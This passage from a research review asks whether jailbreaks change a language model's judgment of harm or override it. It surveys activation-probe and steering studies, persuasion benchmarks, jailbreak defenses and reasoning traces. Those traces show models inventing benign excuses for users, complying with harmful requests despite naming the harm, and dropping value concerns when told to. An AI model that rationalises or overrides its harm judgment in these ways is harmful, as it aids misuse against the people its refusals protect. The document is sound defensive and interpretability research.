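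Low accuracy doesn't rule out a shared feature, however. Each held-out test contained 300 or 600 attempts, apparently all of those using the attack, so successes and failures were unbalanced. Suppose an attack succeeds 30 times out of 100, and a probe scores every success higher than every failure. If the new format raises all the scores above the probe's cutoff, the probe will predict 100 successes and be right only 30% of the time, even though it ranked the attempts perfectly. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that there may be universal features their probes can't detect.

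They also used the probes to edit the activations. Edits guided by nonlinear probes raised average compliance with plain harmful requests from 21% to 41%, or lowered it to about 5%. Edits guided by linear probes, which correspond to a single direction, raised it only to 28% or lowered it only to 15%. If the relevant features are nonlinear, every study that relies on one direction misses part of them. But the advantage depended on the setup. When the probes were trained on a single middle layer and the check on damage to the model's other abilities was looser, linear edits raised compliance to 33% and nonlinear edits only to 22%.

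The result supports the idea that the mechanism depends on the attack, but it doesn't show which attacks change a judgment and which override it, because the probes predict whether an attack succeeds rather than harm. None of the attack methods named in the results appeals to authority, evidence or sympathy. The closest are invented characters and the fake developer mode that Ball and colleagues also tested.

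Ball and colleagues found that a vector from one kind of jailbreak can stop others. This is compatible with the previous result, because pushing a model strongly toward refusal can stop attacks that work in different ways.

### Why the measurements disagree

The studies behind the three positions differ in almost every choice that could affect the answer.

| | Ball and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Chua and colleagues |
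|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 26 kinds, mostly templates and changes of style | Nonsense strings, persuasion, templates | DAN, PAIR, CodeAttack |
| Models | Seven, including Vicuna and MPT | Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen2 | Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 |
| Where they read harm | End of the instruction | End of the instruction | End of the instruction, and during the answer |
| Harmless comparison prompts | The harmful questions, minimally reworded | Harmless requests that the model accepted | Unrelated prompts from a chat dataset |
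| Measure | Average shift away from the plain request | Which cluster each prompt is nearer to | Average position of successful attacks |

Differences in attacks and models could explain much of the conflict. Most of Ball and colleagues' attacks failed on the Llama models, so their clearest results come from models that Zhao and colleagues didn't study. Only Zhao and colleagues took readings on persuasion prompts, and their result was mixed, since a quarter of the successful prompts in Qwen2 fell on the harmless side.

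An average shift can also hide such a mixture. For example, ten requests might each score +0.3 on Zhao and colleagues' scale when asked plainly, where a positive score means nearer to the harmful cluster. An attack then lowers six of them to +0.2 and the other four to −0.2. The average falls from 0.30 to 0.04, which looks as if the harm signal has nearly disappeared, although no request scores close to 0.04. Six of the ten are still on the harmful side, so the attack would have changed the judgment in four cases.

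The layer being read may matter as well. Chua and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions were most similar around layer 12 of 32 and most distinct between layers 20 and 28. Ball and colleagues used a middle layer, where it may be harder to tell the two directions apart. In Qwen2.5, the similarity did not peak in the middle layers, so this may not hold for every model.

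### A check that both directions pass

A more basic problem is that Ball and colleagues' vector may represent refusal rather than harmfulness. They took the refusals it induces on harmless questions as confirmation that it represents harmfulness, but Zhao and colleagues showed that harmfulness and refusal directions both induce such refusals.

The reworded questions don't solve this, because a model still typically refuses the harmful version and answers the harmless one. The vector could therefore reflect recognition of harm, refusal or both, as could Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction. If the vector mostly tracks refusal, Ball and colleagues' main result would support the rival position, because the jailbreaks would have lowered the refusal signal and might not have changed the harm judgment.

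In the October 2024 version of the study, Ball and colleagues read the model's activations at the tag that closes the instruction. That tag is part of the formatting that follows a request, and Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the end of that formatting cluster by whether the model refuses. If the 2026 version used the same tag, the vector probably contains more refusal than its name suggests.

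A better check would be Zhao and colleagues' reply inversion task, in which the model answers whether a request could cause harm. If researchers added Ball and colleagues' vector to the cake request, the answer should change from "No" to "Certainly" if the vector carries harmfulness, and stay "No" if it carries only refusal. A mixed vector could still push the answer both ways.

Chua and colleagues' harmfulness and refusal directions need the same check. The researchers computed both from the same harmful and harmless prompts, so only the token position distinguishes the two directions.

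### Harm or wording

One objection to all of these studies is that a probe may detect the topic or phrasing of harmful prompts rather than harm. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for this objection in *False Sense of Security*. They trained probes on seven open models, with 4 to 72 billion parameters, to distinguish a set of harmful prompts from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The probes were right at least 98% of the time on new prompts from the same collections. They caught between 0% and 30.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a collection not used in training.

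Random guessing would have caught half, so the probes must have learned a misleading cue, probably the prompts' format. One of the two harmful training sets consists of questions, while Alpaca consists of instructions. A probe could do well in training by distinguishing questions from instructions, and then classify harmful instructions as safe.

Two further experiments support this reading. Simple classifiers that only counted words and short phrases were nearly as accurate as the probes on familiar data. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite harmful prompts as harmless ones with the same grammar, so that a request about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts as malicious. When GPT-4o changed the phrasing too, the probes flagged between 0% and 17%.

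The objection affects some of the three positions more than others. Ball and colleagues' harmful and harmless questions share most of their words, as the bomb and bread requests do, so the objection applies less to their vector. Chua and colleagues compared blunt harmful requests with ordinary chat prompts, which differ in many ways besides harm.

Maruyama and Pace computed directions for seven kinds of harm at 39 points in the training of one model, Olmo 3 7B, and measured how often a harmful prompt scored higher than a harmless one. On this measure, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The directions were above 0.9 almost from the start, when the model had learned almost nothing. A nearly untrained model can't have a concept of harm, so the prompts' vocabulary must have been enough to separate them.

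When Maruyama and Pace replaced the vocabulary of the test prompts, scores from early in training dropped to between 0.6 and 0.8, but scores were high again by the end of training. They also compared harmful prompts with Wang and colleagues' harmless rewrites. On this comparison, the untrained model scored close to chance, and scores rose fairly steadily during training. The finished model therefore seems to represent something about harm beyond particular words.

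This result can be consistent with Wang and colleagues' false alarms because the two studies measured different things. Suppose a probe responds to both harm and phrasing, scoring harmful prompts 8, their harmless rewrites 5 and ordinary instructions 1. With a cutoff of 4.5, halfway between 8 and 1, it flags every rewrite but still scores every harmful prompt higher than every rewrite.

Maruyama and Pace also found that different types of harm have different directions. Those for violence, other crime and drugs were similar, while the direction for privacy violations was consistently further from the rest. A low reading on a general harm direction is therefore weaker evidence of a changed judgment for a privacy request than for a violent one. Studies may also disagree simply because they use different mixtures of harm.

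The best reply to the objection is causal evidence from Olmo, where the earliest directions separated prompts well but only later ones reliably controlled the finished model. Adding later directions sometimes made the model refuse nearly everything. Subtracting them reduced refusals only modestly, which counts against the view that lowering the harm signal is enough to produce compliance. But Maruyama and Pace measured these effects by refusals, which they acknowledge are only a stand-in for harmfulness.

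Zhao and colleagues' experiment is stronger because they asked the model about harm. Adding their harmfulness direction changed the model's answer about the cake request, even though the request's wording stayed the same. A direction that represented only phrasing would be unlikely to change that answer.

Even so, a direction can affect the harm judgment and still give misleading readings. Suppose a model represents each prompt with two coordinates, the first for harm and the second for how much the prompt sounds like a typical harmful request. If plain harmful prompts average (3, 3) and harmless ones (1, 1), the difference is (2, 2), and a reading along it weights both coordinates equally. Adding (2, 2) to a typical harmless prompt raises its harm coordinate to 3, so the causal test succeeds. But a harmful request reworded to sound innocent might be at (3, 0). Its coordinates sum to 3, which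 is closer to the harmless prompts' 2 than to the harmful prompts' 6, so it reads as harmless even though its harm coordinate is still 3.

This could explain Chua and colleagues' results for the three attacks. DAN surrounds a request with a character description and can leave its wording unchanged, and the harm reading stayed high. PAIR and CodeAttack change the wording, and the readings fell. Under PAIR they fell below those of harmless prompts, which taken literally would mean the model judged disguised harmful requests safer than everyday questions. Chua and colleagues attribute this to PAIR's educational phrasing, which makes it doubtful that the reading reflects a judgment of harm. Putting harmless requests through the same three attacks would help settle this, because if their readings fell as far as those of the harmful requests, the drop would come from the wording.

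## What paraphrase tests and stripped-context reruns show

Paraphrase tests and stripped-context reruns require only the ability to send a model messages, whereas reading its activations requires access to its internals. In a paraphrase test, researchers reword a request while keeping its aim, to see whether wording alone changes the model's judgment or compliance. In a stripped-context rerun, they remove the argument or claimed context from a prompt that worked and resubmit the core request.

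Paraphrase tests and stripped-context reruns each support a fairly narrow inference. If a model refuses a request in one wording and answers it in another, its decision depends on the wording as well as the request's aim. If it answers a request with the context and refuses it without, the context made the difference. If it also answers without the context, the context wasn't needed and the prompt wasn't a jailbreak. But researchers usually record only whether the model complied, which can't show whether the context changed the model's judgment of harm or overrode it.

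### A design that separates the positions

A fuller design uses four versions of every request: the original wording and a rewording, each with and without the context. For each version, the researchers let the model respond in one copy of the conversation and ask it in another whether the request is harmful. They need separate copies because asking about harm can itself make a model refuse. The numbers in this table are illustrative.

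| Version of the request | Model complies | Model says "harmful" under revised recognition | Model says "harmful" under override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording, no context | 5% | 95% | 95% |
| Reworded, no context | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Original wording, with context | 60% | 40% | 95% |
| Reworded, with context | 70% | 30% | 90% |

Here the context raises compliance by 55 to 60 points, while rewording raises it by only 5 to 10. If the context changes the model's judgment of harm, and the model refuses exactly the requests it labels harmful, then the share it labels harmful falls as compliance rises. If the context overrides that judgment, compliance rises but the model's answers about harm stay the same.

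If the mechanism depends on the attack, both patterns should appear. For example, a claimed profession might change the model's judgment of harm, while flattery might override it. Researchers would have to analyze each kind of context separately, because averaging across them would hide the difference.

The rows without context are the same under both positions. A rerun in which the model answers "harmful" therefore shows only that it can recognize the bare request as harmful, and leaves open whether it recognized the harm when the context was present. Even a model that believed the locksmith would not help on the rerun, because removing the story raises its estimate of the chance of misuse from 2% back to 10%. Researchers must therefore also ask the model whether the request is harmful with the context present.

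Researchers also need to match the model's response to each request with its judgment of whether that request is harmful. Suppose a model complies with 60 of 100 requests in context and calls 50 of the 100 harmful. Those 50 might be the 40 it refused plus 10 it complied with, or it might have complied with all 50, so the number of apparent overrides could be anywhere from 10 to 50.

When researchers ask the model about harm, they should ask separately how likely this user is to misuse the answer and how bad the result would be. They should also put harmless requests in the same context, to check whether the model calls everything there harmful. Even then, they have only the model's report, and the pressure that made it comply might also make it deny the harm. If it does call the request harmful, that report, like a surviving harm signal, doesn't show whether other considerations outweighed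 the harm or the jailbreak suppressed refusal.

### Persuasive rewordings of fixed requests

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) contains the best-known set of controlled rewordings. It has 440 unsafe requests, ten for each of 44 topics, and rewords each one in 20 ways. Five of the rewordings use persuasion techniques: logical appeal, authority endorsement, expert endorsement, evidence, and misrepresentation. The others change the writing style, encode the request or translate it. Researchers can therefore compare a persuasive rewording with an ordinary rewording of the same request.

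Xie and colleagues tested eight models on the rewordings. They trained a small model on human judgments to classify whether each answer gave substantial help. An answer that did counted as compliance even if it included an ethical warning.

| Model | Plain request | As a question | With technical terms | Average of five persuasive rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 32% | 49% | 90% |
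| GPT-3.5 | 16% | 15% | 31% | 68% |
| Llama 3 8B | 22% | 24% | 32% | 53% |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% | 34% | 45% | 71% |
| Gemma 7B | 18% | 17% | 35% | 78% |
| Vicuna 7B | 35% | 27% | 48% | 71% |
| Mistral 7B | 67% | 54% | 83% | 83% |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 68% | 57% | 76% | 82% |

Turning a request into a question left compliance about the same or lowered it. Using technical terms raised it by 8 to 19 points, and persuasion usually raised it much more. So for most of these models, persuasion had an effect that rewording alone did not. Mistral was an exception. Technical terms raised its compliance as much as persuasion did, but it already complied with two thirds of the plain requests.

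Evidence was the least effective of the five persuasion techniques, or tied for least effective, on every model. This is a little surprising if persuasion works by changing the model's beliefs, since a careful listener should respond most to evidence. But the evidence in the rewordings may have been poor.

A persuasive rewording changes a request's wording and adds context at the same time. The benchmark compares these reworded requests with the originals, which have no added context, so its results can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the context. It also records only compliance, which was sometimes hard to judge because some answers to persuasive prompts contained lists that looked like help but didn't fulfill the request.

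These models are now old, but persuasion still stands out in a more recent run of the benchmark. *PsychoSafe* (Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026) used it to test versions of Qwen 3.5 27B as part of a project on more supportive refusals. In one set of results, the model complied with 59.3% of the requests that used logical appeal, 49.4% of those that used misrepresentation and 45.2% of those that used evidence, compared with an average of 25.4% over all the rewordings. That average is a low point of comparison, though, because it includes encoded requests, which most of the 2024 models couldn't decode and so rarely complied with.

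*Into the Gray Zone* (Hung, Yang and colleagues, April 2026) separated the effect of context from that of wording, using 20 harmful requests to Qwen3-8B. Adding academic context alone left the model's attention to the sensitive words high. Adding the context and rewording the request lowered it. The attack's requests also fell between benign and harmful ones in the model's activations. Attention measures how much the model draws on each word, not what it concludes about the request, and neither result shows that the model judged the requests harmless.

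### When rewording changes the request

A paraphrase test depends on the reworded request keeping the same aim, which it often doesn't quite do. About 10% of the reworded requests in Ghandeharioun and colleagues' 2024 study, for instance, were no longer harmful, so a model that answered them made no mistake.

GPT-4o refused 70% of the plain requests on SORRY-Bench. If rewording made a tenth of those harmless and GPT-4o then answered them all, compliance would rise by 7 points, far less than the 60 points that persuasion added. But the same problem could fully explain a small effect. The 10% figure also comes from the 2024 rewrites, and nobody has shown that it holds for persuasive rewordings, which may change requests more often.

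A rewording can also make a request milder without making it harmless, for instance by asking how a kind of fraud works instead of how to commit it. Answering then does less harm, so a model that lowers its harm judgment has understood the new request correctly. In the full design, this would look as if the attack had fooled the model. To check for it, researchers could remove the persuasive language from each rewording, leave the new request unchanged, and have people compare its harmfulness with the original's.

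Ghandeharioun and colleagues used their harmless rewrites as a comparison group. Editing the model's internal representation of the user mainly changed its willingness to answer the requests that were still harmful. A similar group in persuasion studies would show whether an argument specifically affects how the model responds to harmful requests or just makes it more willing to answer anything.

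### Reducing a prompt to its core request

Some jailbreak defenses are in effect automated stripped-context reruns. Zeng and colleagues, whose persuasive prompts had succeeded on more than 90% of requests, tried an early version in 2024. Another model reduced each prompt to a summary of its core request, and the target model received only that summary.

They tested two summarizers, GPT-4 with an instruction to summarize and a version of GPT-3.5 trained on pairs of persuasive prompts and the plain harmful requests behind them. The training data included some ordinary requests so that the summarizer wouldn't turn every prompt into a harmful request. They also tried paraphrasing the prompt, and leaving it unchanged but telling the target model that it isn't easily persuaded and knows right from wrong. The table shows attack success and, in the last column, the quality of GPT-4's answers to ordinary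 requests on a 10-point scale.

| Defense | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 94% | 92% | 8.97 |
| Paraphrase | 34% | 58% | 60% | 7.99 |
| Summary by GPT-4 | 22% | 42% | 46% | 6.51 |
| Summary by trained model | 2% | 4% | 2% | 6.65 |
| Instruction to resist persuasion | 30% | 12% | 38% | 8.85 |

Paraphrasing, which changes the words but keeps the argument, stopped about a third of the successful attacks on GPT-4. Those attacks may have depended on exact wording, or some may have worked by luck, since each prompt was the one that finally succeeded after as many as 400 attempts. Sending the same prompts again unchanged would show how many fail on a second try even without paraphrasing.

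The summaries are weaker evidence than they seem that the context was responsible. GPT-4 refused nearly everything once the trained summarizer had removed the context, but almost half of the attacks still worked with GPT-4's own summaries. The target was the same, so the difference must come from how the summarizers worded the request. The trained one had learned to recover plain harmful requests, which is the form that the targets refuse.

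In one published example, a persuasive message asks for a high-level description of the chemistry of homemade explosives, and the trained summarizer turns it into a question about how to make one. GPT-4 refused the summary, but the summary asks for something more dangerous than the message did, so the refusal doesn't show how GPT-4 would have judged the milder request on its own.

The summaries also made ordinary answers noticeably worse. Summaries drop details that matter, which in a real conversation may include a true and relevant account of who is asking. A system that always ignores context will therefore refuse some people with legitimate requests, such as real locksmiths.

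The instruction to resist persuasion is a more relevant test of the harm judgment because it left the persuasive message in place. On GPT-3.5, it cut the jailbreak success rate from 94% to 12%, a larger drop than GPT-4's summaries produced. If the messages had convinced GPT-3.5 that the requests were benign, it isn't obvious why a general reminder would undo that, so the result fits somewhat better with a model that could still recognize the harm but wasn't acting on it. But the instruction also mentions persuasion, which may have made the model suspicious of the user and so raised its estimate of q, the chance of misuse.

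### Inferring the request from the answer

An attacker can write a prompt that confuses a summarizer. *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by working from the target model's answer. The target first answers the prompt. A second model sees only that answer and guesses what the user asked for. The target then receives the guess as a new request, and if it refuses, the system refuses the original prompt too.

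Without a defense, GPT-3.5 resisted 8% of the persuasive prompts from Zeng and colleagues. It resisted 38% with paraphrasing and 70% with backtranslation, so backtranslation stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. GPT-3.5 could evidently detect something to refuse in many of these requests once the persuasive text was gone.

But the guess is biased toward harmful readings of the original request. If several requests could have produced the answer, the guessing model has instructions to choose the most harmful one. The guess is also based on an answer that already contains harmful details, which the user may not have asked for explicitly. Either could make GPT-3.5 refuse the guess even if it judged the original request reasonably.

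This problem occurs in practice with harmless requests. When Wang and colleagues used backtranslation with Vicuna 13B, the quality of its answers to ordinary requests fell from 6.80 to 6.11 out of 10, because some guessed requests didn't match the answer and the model refused them. Discarding guesses that fit the answer poorly raised the score to 6.34.

A recent successor, SENTINEL, scores the core request internally instead of resubmitting it (Chen, Wang and colleagues, *Reactivating Alignment*, 2026). While the model is writing, SENTINEL compares short stretches of the prompt with short stretches of the answer and keeps the parts closest in meaning, assuming that the answer will follow the user's real aim. It then measures the kept text along the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues and stops the answer if the reading is unusually high.

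On Llama 2 7B, readings for whole jailbreak prompts overlapped with those for harmless prompts. When SENTINEL kept only the matching parts, the readings for jailbreaks rose clearly, while those for ordinary and borderline harmless requests stayed about the same. The attacks included PAIR, whose rewordings can resemble false context, but none was built around persuasion. SENTINEL cut PAIR's success rate from 26% to 2.3% on Llama 2 and from 67% to 2% on Mistral 7B. It also raised Mistral's refusal rate on borderline harmless requests from 2% to 25%.

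Chen and colleagues also plotted the activations of Vicuna 7B. The full jailbreak prompts formed a group far from both the ordinary harmful prompts and the ordinary harmless ones, while most of the extracted text fell in the harmful region. If this is right, a full jailbreak prompt may get a low reading because it is too unlike the examples from which the researchers computed the direction, rather than because the model judged the request benign.

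The higher readings don't prove that Llama 2 had recognized the harm all along. The extracted text comes from the answer as well as the prompt, so harmful text that the model had already written may have raised the reading. The direction also mixes recognition of harm with refusal, as earlier sections explained. Most importantly, SENTINEL takes the reading after most of the context has been removed.

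### Asking while the context is still there

Some of the same studies contain rough versions of the missing measurement. Wang and colleagues compared backtranslation with a simpler defense, in which GPT-3.5 rated how harmful its own response to the prompt was and the system refused if the rating was too high. The table shows the share of attacks GPT-3.5 resisted in each case. AutoDAN is an automated search for jailbreak prompts that work.

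| Attack | No defense | Model rates its own response | Model receives the inferred request |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 64% | 96% | 98% |
| PAIR | 36% | 66% | 88% |
| Persuasion | 8% | 30% | 70% |

The rating caught nearly nine in ten of the AutoDAN attacks that would otherwise have succeeded (32 of 36 percentage points), about half of the PAIR attacks and only about a quarter of the persuasion attacks. So GPT-3.5 could often tell that a response was harmful, but much less often when persuasion had produced it. Revised recognition predicts this difference, which is some of the better behavioral evidence for that position.

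Other explanations are possible, however. Persuasive prompts may have produced milder responses, which would deserve lower ratings. The AutoDAN test used an older version of GPT-3.5, and the persuasion test used a different grader to decide which attacks had succeeded. The model was also rating a response rather than how likely the user was to misuse it.

*Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) includes a comparison defense in which the model judged whether the full prompt was harmful before responding. On a set of elaborate prompts that hide harmful requests, this cut attack success from 82% to 3% with DeepSeek 67B, but only from 73% to 58% with Vicuna 7B. On a set of role-play jailbreaks, success with DeepSeek fell only from 53% to 30%. Whether a model calls a request harmful in context therefore seems to depend on both the model and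 the attack. Attack success is only a rough guide to the model's harm judgments, since in a few cases the check made attacks more successful. None of these attacks relied mainly on persuasion.

The main defense tested, intention analysis, has two steps. The model first states the essential intention behind the prompt, with the whole jailbreak still in place. It then answers, with instructions to keep that intention in mind and follow safety policy. Average attack success on the five most vulnerable models fell from 72.7% to 3.8%.

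Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the models had stated the prompts' intentions correctly. Most models identified more than 90% of the harmful aims in the elaborate prompts, but without the defense they gave safe responses only about 30% of the time. At first sight this is strong evidence for override, because the models could identify the harmful aim even with the context present and usually complied anyway.

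But the instruction tells the model to consider safety, ethics and legality while it looks for the intention. The model may notice the harm only because of that instruction, which it didn't have in the undefended run. A model can also name an aim without judging it harmful. For example, it can correctly state that someone wants to open a lock without a key and still believe that the person is a locksmith. Vicuna 7B identified nearly all the aims in the elaborate prompts, yet most of the attacks on it still succeeded when it had to judge whether those prompts were harmful.

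MPT-30B is a more convincing case. It also identified nearly all the aims, and having it judge the prompts for harm cut attack success from 90% to 9%, so it could usually tell that they were harmful. It still gave harmful responses to about 19% of the prompts after stating the intention, and in many of those cases the harmful aim was already written in the conversation when it complied. That looks like an override, though Zhang and colleagues didn't match the harm judgments to the responses prompt by prompt.

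The success of intention analysis as a defense is much weaker evidence about what the models had recognized. When the researchers replaced the stated intentions with a meaningless placeholder or random tokens, the success rate of role-play jailbreaks rose somewhat but stayed below 10%, even with no correct intentions. Much of the protection must come from the format and the safety instructions, which can make a model refuse whether or not it understood the request.

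## What models write when they reason about a request

Reasoning models write out their reasoning, called a trace, before they answer, so researchers can look there for a harm judgment without asking the model for one. In the trace, a model may write that a request is harmful, give a reason for helping anyway, or never mention harm.

In the most detailed study, *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) found that open reasoning models often invented false context themselves, even though nobody had tried to persuade them. When a prompt asked for a plan to steal customers' credit card details from a store, a model might suppose that the user was a security professional testing the store's defenses, although the prompt contained no such claim.

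### Excuses that no user supplied

Yong and Bach gave the 313 harmful prompts in StrongREJECT, a standard benchmark, to reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Developers had trained these models further on subjects such as mathematics and code. Each model could reason for 500 tokens. GPT-5 graded each final answer from 1 to 5, and any answer graded above 1 counted as harmful, even if it contained just one useful detail.

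The original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the prompts, while the reasoning models trained from them did so for between 60% and 95%. GPT-5 also marked the sentences in each trace that gave an excuse for helping. Yong and Bach checked its labels against 250 traces they had labeled by hand. When GPT-5 reported an excuse in a trace, it was right 93.9% of the time, and it found 93.0% of the traces that contained one. Depending on the model, 20% to 60% of the harmful answers followed an excuse. Yong and Bach acknowledge that the others must have a different explanation.

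In more than 85% of the cases with an excuse, the model had also written in its trace that the request was harmful or illegal. This figure is high partly because GPT-5's instructions defined an excuse as a sentence in which the model "clearly understands that the request is harmful" and rationalizes helping anyway. If 20% to 60% of harmful answers involve an excuse, and the model also calls the request harmful or illegal in 85% of those, then the study documents explicit recognition of harm or illegality in roughly 17% to 51% of all harmful answers.

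### What a direct question measures

Yong and Bach also gave the reasoning models each bare prompt and asked whether it was safe or unsafe. The models answered "unsafe" 95% to 99% of the time, so the extra training had apparently not removed their ability to recognize harm. But this test used only harmful prompts, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%.

A bigger problem is that the model answers the request after writing its own excuse, but answers the direct question right after the bare prompt. If the model has supposed that the user is testing the store's defenses, its estimate of the chance of misuse (q) may have dropped, so it can call the bare request unsafe and still help without contradicting itself. The direct question is like a stripped-context rerun, except that the model wrote the missing context itself.

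A better test would pose the question in a copy of the conversation that ends just before the model answers the request. It would also include a question about how likely this user is to misuse the answer, because Yong and Bach's question defined "unsafe" only as violating ethical guidelines or potentially causing harm.

### The harm reading during the reasoning

Yong and Bach measured what happened inside one model, s1.1-7B, while it reasoned. They computed two directions from the Qwen chat model it is based on, one for perceived harmfulness and one for compliance. They found the harmfulness direction by comparing the chat model's activations when it was told to treat every request as harmful with those when it was told to treat every request as benign. They found the compliance direction the same way, using instructions to help or to refuse. The two directions were nearly perpendicular.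 A test similar to Zhao and colleagues' reply inversion task also distinguished them, since subtracting the harmfulness direction made the model call a harmful request safe, while subtracting the compliance direction made it decline to classify the request.

The researchers then followed 102 traces sentence by sentence. Whenever the model wrote a sentence that made an excuse, they also had it rewrite the sentence until GPT-5 no longer classified it as an excuse. The table shows the average change in each reading over the sentence.

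| Sentence | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Excuse | +3.1 | −2.9 |
| Rewritten without an excuse | −0.2 | +0.1 |

The text before the sentence was identical in both versions, so the excuse must have caused the difference. But this comparison doesn't show whether rewriting the sentence changed the final answer. An excuse also adds harmless words such as "student" or "story", which may account for some of the drop.

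Without steering, about 90% of the answers after an excuse outlined how to carry out the request. When Yong and Bach added the perceived-harmfulness direction just after the excuse, the model refused more often, especially with stronger additions. We would expect this if the excuse had worked by lowering perceived harm, but, as with Ball and colleagues' subtraction test, the refusals might have returned however the excuse had worked. Subtracting the compliance direction also brought refusals back.

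It's also unclear whether the model still represented the request as harmful after the drop. Before any reasoning had begun, the StrongREJECT prompts scored as safe when Yong and Bach computed the harmfulness direction from the chat model's responses, but as clearly unsafe when they computed it from the prompts. The drop at the excuses appeared with both methods, so excuses do seem to lower the harm signal.

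The size of the drop varied with the kind of excuse. The table's second column shows which term of the decision rule each excuse would change if it were true.

| Excuse | Term it bears on | Change in perceived harmfulness | Change in compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user means well | q | −4.1 | +2.8 |
| The situation is hypothetical | q or H | −3.5 | +4.4 |
| Helping could do some good | B | −3.3 | +3.2 |
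| The purpose is educational | q and B | −3.1 | +3.5 |
| The request is for fiction | q or H | −3.0 | +2.9 |
| The law might allow an exception | none directly | −1.9 | +2.6 |

Assuming good intent lowered the perceived-harm reading the most and speculating about the law lowered it the least, which makes sense if the reading tracks a harm judgment. The reading also fell by 3.3 when the model considered the good that helping could do (third row). This is harder to explain, because a benefit doesn't by itself make a request less harmful. Perhaps thinking about benefits also makes the model judge the user more favorably. Or the reading may reflect how acceptable the request seems overall, and so fall whenever the model finds a good enough reason to help. In that case, the reading couldn't show whether the model judged the request less harmful or judged that the benefits outweighed the harm.

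### Whether the excuse or the compliance comes first

A user's claim to be a locksmith is at least weak evidence about the user, but a model gains no evidence by guessing that the user might be one. A careful reasoner would have allowed for that possibility in its first estimate of q. So if q falls after such a guess, something other than evidence must have lowered it.

Yong and Bach think that the extra training made the models more compliant, and that the models then play down the harm in order to comply. Before s1.1-7B had written any reasoning, its compliance reading on the harmful prompts was already strongly positive, while the original chat model's was strongly negative. If Yong and Bach are right, the model's judgment changes because it already tends to comply. This is more like an override than ordinary revised recognition, where the model helps because its judgment has changed.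 A monitor that read only the harm signal just before the answer could miss the difference.

The effect of safety training supports this explanation. Yong and Bach retrained the model with 50 added examples of identifying the policy that a request violates and then refusing. The share of StrongREJECT prompts that got harmful answers fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, with no loss of reasoning ability. About 37% of the retrained model's safe outputs still contained excuses in the reasoning. One trace mentions that the user might be curious or studying, but concludes that it is better to refuse. The retrained model also had a lower compliance reading. Evidently, an excuse leads to a harmful answer only if the model is already inclined to give one.

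The 50 examples protected the model less well against deliberate attacks. On WildJailbreak, a collection of prompts that use many jailbreak tactics, the attack success rate fell from 90.7% to 19.7%.

Yong and Bach also attached to the harmful prompts the excuses that s1.1-7B had written, and gave them to ordinary chat models. The excuses could jailbreak the Qwen model that s1.1-7B came from and models from other families. The same sentences can work as false context from a user, which is the best reason to think that these results are relevant to false-context attacks. But this doesn't prove that the excuses work the same way in a user's prompt as in a model's own reasoning.

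### Answering with a warning

In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied the same phenomenon using 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak. They divided each trace into three stages, in which the model notices a risk, analyzes it and decides how to respond. A separate model judged whether the first stage explicitly identified the risk. Nearly 80% of the harmful answers they analyzed came after the model had recognized the harm and then set that judgment aside. For DeepSeek-R1, the figure was 93.7%.

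Across five models, the model added a warning and answered anyway in 57% to 59% of these cases. In another 37% to 41%, it reinterpreted the user's intent as benign. In the remaining 2% to 5%, it got caught up in complicated or contradictory logic in the prompt.

Mao and colleagues' figure of nearly 80% is higher than Yong and Bach's 20% to 60%, but it also includes warnings. Benign reinterpretations alone would account for about 40% of that 80%, or roughly a third of the harmful answers, which is within Yong and Bach's range. The two studies used different prompts and judges, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

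Answering with a warning can look like an override, because the model names the harm and helps without explaining the harm away. But Mao and colleagues describe these as cases in which the model assumes that a warning will reduce the harm sufficiently. If the model believed this, even mistakenly, it would have lowered its estimate of H, which would be revised recognition. Researchers could test for this belief by forbidding the model to include a warning. If the model was relying on the warning to make the answer safe, it should then refuse.

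Mao and colleagues also developed a training method that keeps the model's original statement of the risk and rewrites only the later stages of the trace. It cut Qwen3-32B's rate of harmful answers on WildJailbreak from 35.2% to 3.2%. This result is consistent with the model having already recognized the harm, although other kinds of safety training also lowered the rate.

Traces don't always contain such a clear sequence. *HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,018 harmful traces from four open models and labeled all 56,931 sentences. One label marks sentences where the model recognizes that it should refuse but continues, which is close to overriding its judgment of harm. Two others mark sentences where it recasts the request as permissible or attributes a benign motive to the user, which is close to changing that judgment. In 70% of the traces that reached harmful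 content, none of the five sentences before that content expressed caution or offered an excuse.

This need not contradict Mao and colleagues, because the traces averaged 56 sentences and the model could have recognized the harm well before those five. Still, many traces move into harmful content without a judgment stated nearby. The sentences are also hard to classify. Claude Sonnet 4.6 applied most of the labels, and the best detector that Kakkar and colleagues trained on them scored only 0.64 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms. Counts of how often models explain harm away are therefore approximate.

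### Reasoning under pressure from the user

There is less evidence on user-supplied arguments and roles. *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (2025) includes traces from a request with a fictional setting. The original model wrote that the dialogue could be misused even though it was fictional, and then complied. After safety training, the model made almost the same remark and refused. In this example, recognizing the possible misuse evidently did not decide the outcome.

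*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) tested a more direct kind of pressure by telling models to leave a concern about values out of their answers. DeepSeek-R1 complied on all 100 items. It mentioned the concern in 83 of its traces, and each time it treated leaving the concern out as a condition of the task, without objecting. This resembles an override by instruction, since the model didn't write that the concern was mistaken. But the items involved conflicts between values, and models may handle dangerous requests differently.

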